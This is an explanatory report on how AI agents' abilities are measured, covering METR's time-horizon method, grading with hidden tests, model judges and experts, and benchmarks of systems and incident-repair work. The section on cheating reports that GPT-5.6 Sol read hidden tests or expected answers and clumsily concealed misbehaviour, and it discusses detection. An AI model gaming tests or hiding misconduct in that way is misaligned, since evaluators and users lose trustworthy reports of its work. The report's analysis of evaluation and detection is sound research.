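One is the evaluation-design task, on which METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Even so, Newsroom America reports some improvement. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Both verdicts can be true if "useful" means that METR would adopt the design and the bar is lower than that. A firm deciding whether to replace an evaluation designer would care most about the stricter standard.

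In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR may have used the same material two months earlier, when its pre-release tests of Opus 5.5 included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Human ratings stand in for the correct answer in such a task, so a model can lose points by being wrong or by disagreeing with the raters, and the score alone doesn't show which.

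Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical about AI replacing software engineers, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. One reason is that if three researchers need an afternoon to judge one design, METR can't collect the hundreds of graded attempts it gets from its coding tasks.

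Grading can be more reliable when the graders have already done the work themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors then graded the results.

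The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A test suite would have recorded much of that work as a success, because the agents could do the parts that a program could check.

The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference's anonymous reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this because such reviewers are overloaded and their verdicts are often poor and partly random. The original authors know the problem far better, but they may prefer their own approach to it, and they presumably knew they were grading an agent. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research.

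A software firm could copy the design by taking a project that its engineers have finished but not released, giving an agent the original request and the starting code, and having the same engineers grade the result. They would know which early decisions turned out to matter, and the agent couldn't have seen their solution in its training data.

### How cheating changes a score

Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's usual measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the ReAct scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

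An evaluator who finds such runs has to decide what to do with them. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a set of long tasks. It passes three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if the cheating runs count as failures and 6 out of 10 if they count as successes. If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 3 out of 7. METR made the same three calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon:

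| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 43% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 60% | over 270 hours | not reported |

The choice only doubles the success rate in the example, but it multiplies the model's time horizon by more than 20. This happens because METR has few long tasks, and they largely determine the task length at which a strong model's predicted success rate falls to 50%. If several of them are counted as successes instead of failures, that length rises far beyond the longest task in the suite. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of these tasks, so the confidence interval in the second row is very wide.

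According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results shared by OpenAI.

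Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a firm that wants to use an agent, since the firm didn't get the working software it asked for. Even this rule is lenient, because an honest failure usually shows up in failed tests, while a run that cheated looks like a success until somebody examines it, and by then customers may be using the software.

The same rule can understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes assumes it would have solved all of them. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well on them as on its other runs, which is too generous if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. The evaluator can avoid these guesses by fixing the fault that made cheating possible and running the affected tasks again. The evaluator should also check the wording of the task, because METR believes that prompts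 and instructions influence how often a model cheats. If one clear sentence about what the task forbids stops most of the cheating, the second set of runs gives a usable score.

Undetected cheating counts as success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal an intention to cheat that the finished code doesn't show. METR also saw the model conceal misbehaviour, though fairly clumsily, and warns that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating is therefore good evidence of less cheating only if evaluators have also tested their detection method, for instance by planting known cases and counting how many it finds.

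OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Choosing a grader

Hidden tests are tests that the agent can't read or run while it works. If the agent can see the tests, it may write code that handles only the inputs they use. Hidden tests are the best way to grade the work when the request fully determines what the program should do, as with a program that converts files from one format to another. The evaluator should keep them off the machine where the agent works and run them afterwards on a clean copy of the program. Hidden tests don't help with a request like "make the settings page less confusing", and passing them isn't enough to show that a maintainer would merge the work.

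A model judge is a language model that reads the request and the agent's work and marks the work against written criteria. It can detect copied code or an unclear name, which tests don't check for, and it is cheap enough to use on every attempt. METR already uses models to flag suspicious runs, but people review the flagged runs.

There are reasons to keep human reviewers. The models in METR's November update were worse than people at scoring arguments. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the reviewing agents found low-coverage tests in fewer than half as many tasks as the engineers did. Neither result measures how well models review ordinary patches, where they have the advantage of being able to run the code. But a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may, like Triframe's raters, make the same mistakes as the agent.

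An evaluator can correct for a judge's errors by having experts mark a random sample of the same work. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the patches in the sample that the experts accept and 30% of those they reject. Over the full set, it accepts 54%. If the share of patches that the experts would accept is *p*, then 0.54 = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), so *p* is 40%, which is 14 points lower than the judge's raw score.

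That correction holds only for the kind of work the experts sampled. If a new agent writes more persuasive bad patches, so that the judge accepts 45% of them, the same 54% would mean the experts would accept only 20% of all its patches. So experts need to mark a fresh sample for each new agent. For the same reason, a judge that an agent consults during its work shouldn't also give the final grade. An agent that revises until the judge accepts its patch will sometimes stop at a bad patch that the judge wrongly accepts.

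Expert review is the right method when the claim is about whether code would be merged, its quality or the value of an idea. Reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or an agent did the work, because they may expect too much or too little of AI. They also need to review some human work alongside the agents' work. Without its control group, METR would have blamed the agents for every rejection, including those caused by how strict its maintainers were. When only a few people understand the problem, as in the shadow evaluations, it is more important that reviewers understand it than that they don't know who did the work.

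The drawback is that expert review takes a lot of skilled time. To estimate an acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points either way, an evaluator needs nearly 100 reviews of the agent's patches, and as many reviews of human patches to measure the control equally well. A large evaluation can save some of that time by running hidden tests on every attempt and a model judge on every attempt that passes. Experts should then review a random sample of the attempts that passed the tests, including ones the judge did not flag, because reviewing only flagged work would not show what the judge missed.

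## Turning success rates into a time horizon

After grading, an evaluator has a pass or fail for every run and the time each task takes a human. The overall pass rate is the simplest summary, but it depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Adding fifty one-minute tasks would raise a good agent's pass rate without any change in the agent. METR instead estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies using human time as the scale on the grounds that agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

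### The formula

METR assumes that an agent's success follows a logistic curve, which slopes down from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

```
ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β × log₂( h / t )
```

- *p* is the probability that the agent passes a task.
- *t* is the task's length, in human working time.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as *t*.
- *β* (beta) is the slope, a positive number. Each time *t* doubles, the left side falls by *β*.

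Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 when *p* is 80%. The term log₂(*h*/*t*) is the number of times a task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. If *t* equals *h*, that number is zero, the odds are even and *p* is 50%.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical puzzles, also puts the horizon directly into the formula. Nguyen and Fithian give METR's version, which describes the same curve but has *α* − *β* log₂ *t* on the right side. Here *α* (alpha) sets the overall level of the curve, and the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

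Logistic regression finds the *α* and *β* that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are variants of one another, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families of variants, so METR gives tasks in large families less weight.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate *q*:

```
horizon at q = h ÷ 2^( ln( q / (1 − q) ) / β )
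```

At 80%, ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so a shallow curve (small *β*) puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% horizon.

### A worked case

On its original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, a difference of 3.42 doublings. The left side of the formula falls from 1.386 to zero over those doublings, so the slope is 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41.

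With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The agent's chance of success is 50% at its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, 40% at twice that length and 31% at four times. Because the decline is slow, the agent has a fair chance on tasks much longer than its horizon, but it also fails about a fifth of the tasks that take a person half an hour.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 on the same suite as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a steeper slope of about 0.56. If both curves were exactly right, GPT-5 would be more reliable on very short tasks than the newer and generally stronger Opus 4.5, with a 99% horizon of 29 seconds compared with 7 seconds.

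That is hard to believe, and the difference between 0.41 and 0.56 may be mostly noise. In work for METR, Barry tried giving every model the same slope, so that their curves can't cross. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts results left out of the fit better than separate slopes do, on all but one of 12 measures. The formula is also unreliable at success rates far from those an evaluator has measured, because a small error in the slope produces a large error in a 99% horizon.

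### What if agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of METR's data. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves with every additional *h* minutes, just as a radioactive substance decays with a fixed half-life:

```
p = 2^( −t / h )
```

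Setting *p* to 80% gives *t* = 0.322 × *h*. For Opus 4.5 that is 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 27. Both curves go through 50% at the same point, but they differ on either side of it:

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% | 84% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
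| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% | 25% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% | 6% |

On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and less often on long ones. One explanation is that the risk of failure falls during a task. An agent might make most of its fatal mistakes early, for instance by misreading the instructions. Ord came to favour this view. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as they work.

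The other explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that the agent's success rate halves with every 30 minutes of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 16 hours on the other half. Averaged over both kinds, the agent passes 74% of 30-minute tasks, 60% of one-hour tasks and 53% of 90-minute tasks. It therefore fails 26% of tasks in the first half-hour, 18% of the remaining tasks in the second and 12% in the third. The overall failure rate falls, even though it is constant within each kind, because the agent fails more of the hard tasks early and the remaining tasks are increasingly the easy ones.

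Zhao proves that we can't distinguish between these explanations using a curve like METR's. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate could have produced the curve. The ratio is 9% for Opus 4.5 and 18% for GPT-5, both below that limit. The gap between 27 and 93 minutes rules out a single failure rate shared by every task, but the rate may still be constant within each task.

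If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its chance of passing the task in both of two attempts should equal its chance of passing a task twice as long in one attempt. For Opus 4.5, the chance of passing twice is 40% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, which it passes half the time. That chance would be 25% if all tasks of that length were equally hard, and 50% if the agent always passed half of them and always failed the rest.

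Zhao applied this test to METR's runs. For the five leading models in METR's original data, runs of the same task agreed more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Taken at face value, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later view. On the enlarged suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that runs of a task are independent and that a long task is like a short one that continues, which METR's data can't confirm. Runs could also agree more often because human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Zhao concludes that settling the question would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

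A firm therefore has no good evidence that an agent that has worked for three hours without a mistake is now likely to finish. It has better evidence that some tasks suit an agent and others of the same length don't. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent. A firm would probably learn more from a pilot on its own kinds of task than from the length of the tasks.

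Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. These horizons were about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary ones, so an agent with an ordinary horizon of five hours would have one of just over two hours.

### From GPT-4 to Mythos

METR's January 2026 update allows a comparison of the same models on two suites. TH1 is the original suite of 170 tasks and TH1.1 the enlarged one of 228. These are the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

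| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting that had affected these measurements, so they are now out of date. The mistake is far too small to matter to the overall growth in time horizons, which rose from a few minutes to several hours in under three years.

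The next models' horizons were harder to estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In mid-January, Cotra's median forecast for the best model at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought this much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

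METR's task suite was no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

People then began to estimate horizons indirectly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with each five-point rise in the index. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the relationship between score and horizon continues in a range where nobody has tested it, so they can't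 replace testing models on long tasks.

METR's own response was TH2, a suite with much longer tasks, released with Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, they found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### How fast do horizons double?

If horizons grow exponentially, the best model's horizon *h* after *d* days is

```
h = h₀ × 2^( d / D )
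```

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start and *D* is the doubling time. On the enlarged suite, the best horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 for Opus 4.5, or about six and a half doublings in 32 months. That is one doubling every five months. METR fits a line through all the leading models instead of relying on the first and last, and gets a slightly faster rate.

The result depends on the starting date and the suite:

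| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These rates lead to very different forecasts. Over a year, a horizon grows to about 3.6 times its starting length if it doubles every 196 days, 7 times if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 times if it doubles every 89 days. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on the fewest models.

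Reports of the November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for the older chart, and within the range of 107 to 161 days that METR had already estimated for models since 2023. This figure is good evidence that rapid growth continued, but weak evidence that it sped up.

METR also found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line and better than a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a logistic trend looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different predictions of where growth stops. The exponential's good fit to past data is therefore not evidence that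 growth will continue.

### Too few long tasks

Tasks close in length to an agent's time horizon are the most useful for estimating it. If an agent passes 98% of one-minute tasks, testing it on another hundred of them will do almost nothing to show whether its horizon is 5 hours or 10. The evaluator needs tasks that the agent passes about half the time, and some that it mostly fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that it was difficult to put an upper bound on Opus 4.6's ability because it passed some of the hardest tasks METR had.

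The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If an agent passes half of them, its pass rate on another 31 tasks of the same kind could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. With a slope of 0.41, a pass rate of 68% is nearly two doublings of task length away from 50%. By this rough calculation, the horizon could be about 3.5 times longer or shorter than the estimate, which makes the top of the range about 12 times the bottom.

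The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is also about 12 times the bottom. The match is partly luck, since shorter tasks also help determine the curve and the slope isn't known exactly. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't narrow the interval much, because an agent tends to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time. Adding new tasks helps more. When METR enlarged its suite, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

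These wide intervals can make differences between models look less certain than they are. METR calculates the intervals with a bootstrap over task families, tasks and runs, so they show how much a horizon might change with a different set of tasks. But every model attempts the same tasks. If the long ones happen to be easy for agents, every model's horizon will be too long. Two models can therefore have overlapping intervals even though one is clearly better, so the fair way to compare them is task by task, as it is for scaffolds.

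Lee's doubt still applies to all of the most recent models' results on the old suite. Nobody can tell from the Opus 4.6 results whether progress accelerated in early 2026 or the jump was a statistical artefact.

### Does each doubling mean the same?

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for agents as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. This suggests that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two look like equal progress on METR's chart because both are tenfold increases. METR's formula uses a straight line, so difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models in the data, and their versions predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did.

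A model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 may therefore have improved very little. This mostly affects the early part of the modern series. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that tenfold rise was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The later rise to several hours is better evidence of growing ability, because difficulty does increase with length in that range. Nguyen and Fithian's result concerns how much ability each doubling of the horizon represents, and they don't dispute that the horizons themselves have grown exponentially.

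*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one model is than another, because a small increase in score could reflect a large gain in capability or almost none. Determining whether progress is accelerating requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences in capability.

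Human time only partly works as a scale for agents' ability. An hour is the same length anywhere on the scale, and firms care whether an agent can complete a five-hour task or only a five-minute one. But each doubling in hours needn't be an equal step in ability, as the range from 2 to 30 minutes shows. Claims about how long a task agents can do are therefore safer than claims about how fast they are becoming more capable.

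### How secure is the trend?

The choice of tasks can change the doubling time more than errors in the human times do. In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, which kept METR's choice of tasks, those errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but moved doubling times by less than 10%. When METR changed the suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

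Neither kind of change comes close to removing the growth, however. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than 50 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite, and more than 90 times on the enlarged one. To produce a rise that large by itself, an error would have to be many times larger on long tasks than on short ones. There is good evidence that the best agents of late 2025 could often do tasks that take newcomers several hours. The claim that the pace of progress doubled in 2024 is poorly supported, because it depends on a few models and on which tasks METR happened to include.

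### Is 50% too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He also points out, correctly, that METR's suite has plenty of room left to test models at 80% success, and more at 95%. A model's 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks. METR has many more of these and has usually timed people on them, so the suite can still measure 80% horizons after its 50% estimates become unreliable.

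Marcus's objection applies more to the length of the time horizon than to its growth rate. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates, though it hasn't measured them. If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. But for a firm that needs 80% success, the relevant horizon would still be several doublings below the headline 50% figure. For Opus 4.5 the gap was 3.4 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

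An 80% horizon can also mean either the length at which an agent passes 80% of all tasks, including some unusually hard ones, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a typical task. Zhao cites work by Moss in which allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. METR's figure is the average over all tasks, which is right for a manager who can't tell in advance which tasks will be hard for the agent but too pessimistic for one who can.

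### What a horizon does not mean

METR's page on time horizons answers several common misreadings, and some popular summaries of its chart still invite them:

- It isn't the number of hours an agent can run unattended. METR measures the length of a task by how long people take, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. An agent that runs all night may have spent it on a task that a person could do in an hour.
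- It doesn't cover all tasks of that length. A two-hour horizon is for tasks like those in METR's suite, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within AI companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon on employees' real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.
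- It isn't a share of jobs. An eight-hour horizon matches a working day, but it doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all working days or half of all jobs. METR didn't choose its tasks in proportion to how often professionals do them.

A model with a given time horizon may suit one engineer's work but not another's, depending on how long their tasks are. Suppose one engineer spends a 40-hour week on a single project and the other spends it on 80 half-hour requests. If Opus 4.5's success curve applied to both, the model would have about a 22% chance of completing the project and a 79% chance of completing each request. It would still fail about 17 of the 80 requests on average, and someone would have to identify the failures.

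## Comparing agents and experts on systems tasks

An agent that fixes a bug usually works on a copy of the program. It can run the tests, discard a bad change and start again, and its changes don't affect customers until somebody releases them. Most of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are like this, but systems engineers often have to work on a service while people are using it.

Suppose an online shop's checkout slows down on a busy afternoon. Alerts arrive from six services, but only one has the fault. The engineer has to infer the cause from charts, logs and records of individual requests. She changes a setting, then waits several minutes for the backlog to clear before she can tell whether it helped. Even then, checkout may be faster only because fewer people are shopping. She may lose the evidence if she restarts a server too early, and emptying the queue of unprocessed orders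 would stop the alert but delete the orders.

Engineers can undo some actions only if they have prepared for it. A transaction groups database changes so that engineers can cancel them all before committing, but they need a backup to undo a committed deletion. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) draws on real incidents, including one that Grigorev described in March of that year in *How I dropped our production database*.

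### Equal hours for people and agents

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is still a good model for comparing agents and experts directly. METR gave both groups the same seven machine learning problems, which it later included in its time-horizon suite. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. One problem was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. On most of the problems, experts and agents could check their scores as they worked.

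With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, so nobody spent that long on one problem, and METR counted only the best attempt.

Agents led at first because they wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, who needed time to learn the code. The experts then built on what they had learned. The agents gained less from long runs, so METR divided their time into many shorter ones and took the best score. Each extra run raises the expected best score by less. If the scores of half-hour runs follow a bell curve, the best of four runs (two hours) is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 64 runs (32 hours) is on average 2.3 standard deviations above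 it, so the last 30 hours add only 1.3.

These agents ran on 2024 models such as o1-preview, so the crossover at around eight hours is out of date. METR's design is still worth copying because it compared scores at several deadlines. The agents scored far higher than the experts at two hours and far lower at 32 hours, so testing only one of those deadlines would have given a misleading picture.

### Making programs faster

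Performance engineers make a program faster without changing what it does. Anthropic tests each new model on this kind of work by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

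On this task, an agent achieved a much larger speed-up than a person does in a working day. Its speed-up was 13 times the researcher's, but that ratio isn't a measure of their relative ability. Anthropic reports how long a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, not the best a person could do in a week, and it doesn't report how long the model worked. The ratio also makes the extra time saved sound larger than it is. If the original code takes 52 minutes, the researcher's version takes 13 and the model's takes 1, so the researcher saves 39 minutes and the model saves another 12.

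The gain to a firm also depends on how much of a larger job's running time this code takes up. If it takes up 60%, making it 4 times as fast makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast. Making it 52 times as fast makes the whole job only 2.4 times as fast, because the other 40% takes as long as before.

Anthropic warns that an agent's 52-fold gain on unoptimised code isn't a speed-up of real training, and that the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, the best gains were only 1 to 1.5%. The 52-fold gain is therefore weak evidence that an agent could replace an engineer who maintains code that specialists have been tuning for years.

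### Working at the command line

Systems engineers do much of their work in a terminal, a text window where they type commands to a computer. Terminal-Bench is the best-known test of agents on such work. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, describes version 2.0, which had 89 tasks. The best agents at the time scored under 65%. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the tasks, and the repairs alone raised the score of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1%.

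Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks because many of the older ones had become too easy. Agents may have to produce a database snapshot, a virtual machine or a compiled program, which a separate machine grades so that they can't tamper with the grader. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0. Since the same model's score depends so much on the tasks, a pass rate alone is weak evidence of how close an agent is to matching an engineer.

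The current version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, gives agents eight hours for every task, and the best models now rarely run out of time. The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on this version, 60.3%. The top score when version 3.0 launched was 34.4%, but the fixes and longer time limits may account for part of the rise.

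Terminal-Bench has no human baseline. People wrote a working solution for each task in version 2.0, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how many engineers could do them in eight hours. Probably few engineers could do all of them, since the newer tasks also include mechanical designs and musical scores. A specialist who failed the music tasks might still be much better than the agent at running servers. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' everyday work, so a high score may not mean that an agent is good at routine jobs.

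### Repairing running services

Site reliability engineers keep services available. The most demanding test of late-2026 models on this work is *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). It ran an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat program under simulated traffic, and introduced faults into them. An agent had an hour to find and repair each fault, using logs, measurements and limited permissions.

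The graders watch the service for three minutes after the agent finishes, while new requests arrive. They also restart the repaired part or trigger the fault again, and check that the agent has preserved the data and changed only what it was allowed to. Emptying the queue of orders would stop the alert but fail these checks.

GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the best result, about 64%. Across all reasoning settings, Astra passed an average of 59% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 54%. With only 20 tasks, that gap is too small to establish which is better.

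Agents made their first correct change quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of 2,967 runs they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the runs that failed despite these changes, the service was still outside its normal limits when the agent declared it repaired, often because the fault had left behind a backlog or damaged records. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for example by raising a limit too far after setting it correctly.

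Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the service under load and leave a correct repair alone. Agents that changed nothing more after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. But an agent has more reason to keep making changes when the service is still failing, so the extra changes may be partly a result of failure rather than a cause. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled.

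An agent can also repair a service without knowing what was wrong. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) had agents diagnose each of 90 problems before repairing it. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, repaired 84% of the problems it had diagnosed correctly and 54% of those it had misdiagnosed. Sometimes it recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes it tried different fixes until one worked. A repair without a correct diagnosis restores the service, but the engineers still don't know how to prevent the next failure.

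Unusual faults were harder. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 28% of 13 problems involving new kinds of failure. When a disk returned occasional errors, for instance, every agent whose runs the researchers examined blamed the application, and none suggested checking the disk. The 28% figure is unreliable, however, because Claude Code scored 49% on the same 13 problems when Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the work harder.

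These studies compare agents with one another. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with humans, though on a narrower job, repairing live databases. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its 106 scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. DBA-Bench appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so the gap may since have narrowed. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Astra's 64% on another benchmark is close to human performance, because experts might pass nearly all of that benchmark's tasks.

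Even these tests present one incident at a time. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced about sixty faults in an hour, so roughly six were active at once. They started the agent every two minutes and gave it all the alerts so far and its own notes. The agent earned points for grouping alerts from the same fault, finding the cause and repairing it.

The best system scored 41.3 out of 100, and no system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Fixed rules with no language model scored 33.5, while the best score from Codex or Claude Code was 20.4. Tian and colleagues tested only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and limited each run to less than $8, so stronger agents might do much better. They also removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent had repaired it. No engineers took the test, and they might not have repaired many faults in that time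 either.

### A simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test whether agents can carry out a long intrusion. The intrusion takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

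Finishing a long chain requires very few unrecovered mistakes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a 98.4% chance of success at each step to finish 6 runs in 10 (0.984³² ≈ 0.6), and 96.3% to finish 3 in 10. A small improvement per step can therefore double the completion rate, though with ten attempts each, the difference between the two models could also be luck.

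The human comparison is only an estimate of how long experts would take. Without a success rate for experts, the result can't establish that Mythos Preview is more reliable. It does show that an agent can stay on task through a long operation, which is also necessary for legitimate systems work such as moving a company's services to new servers.

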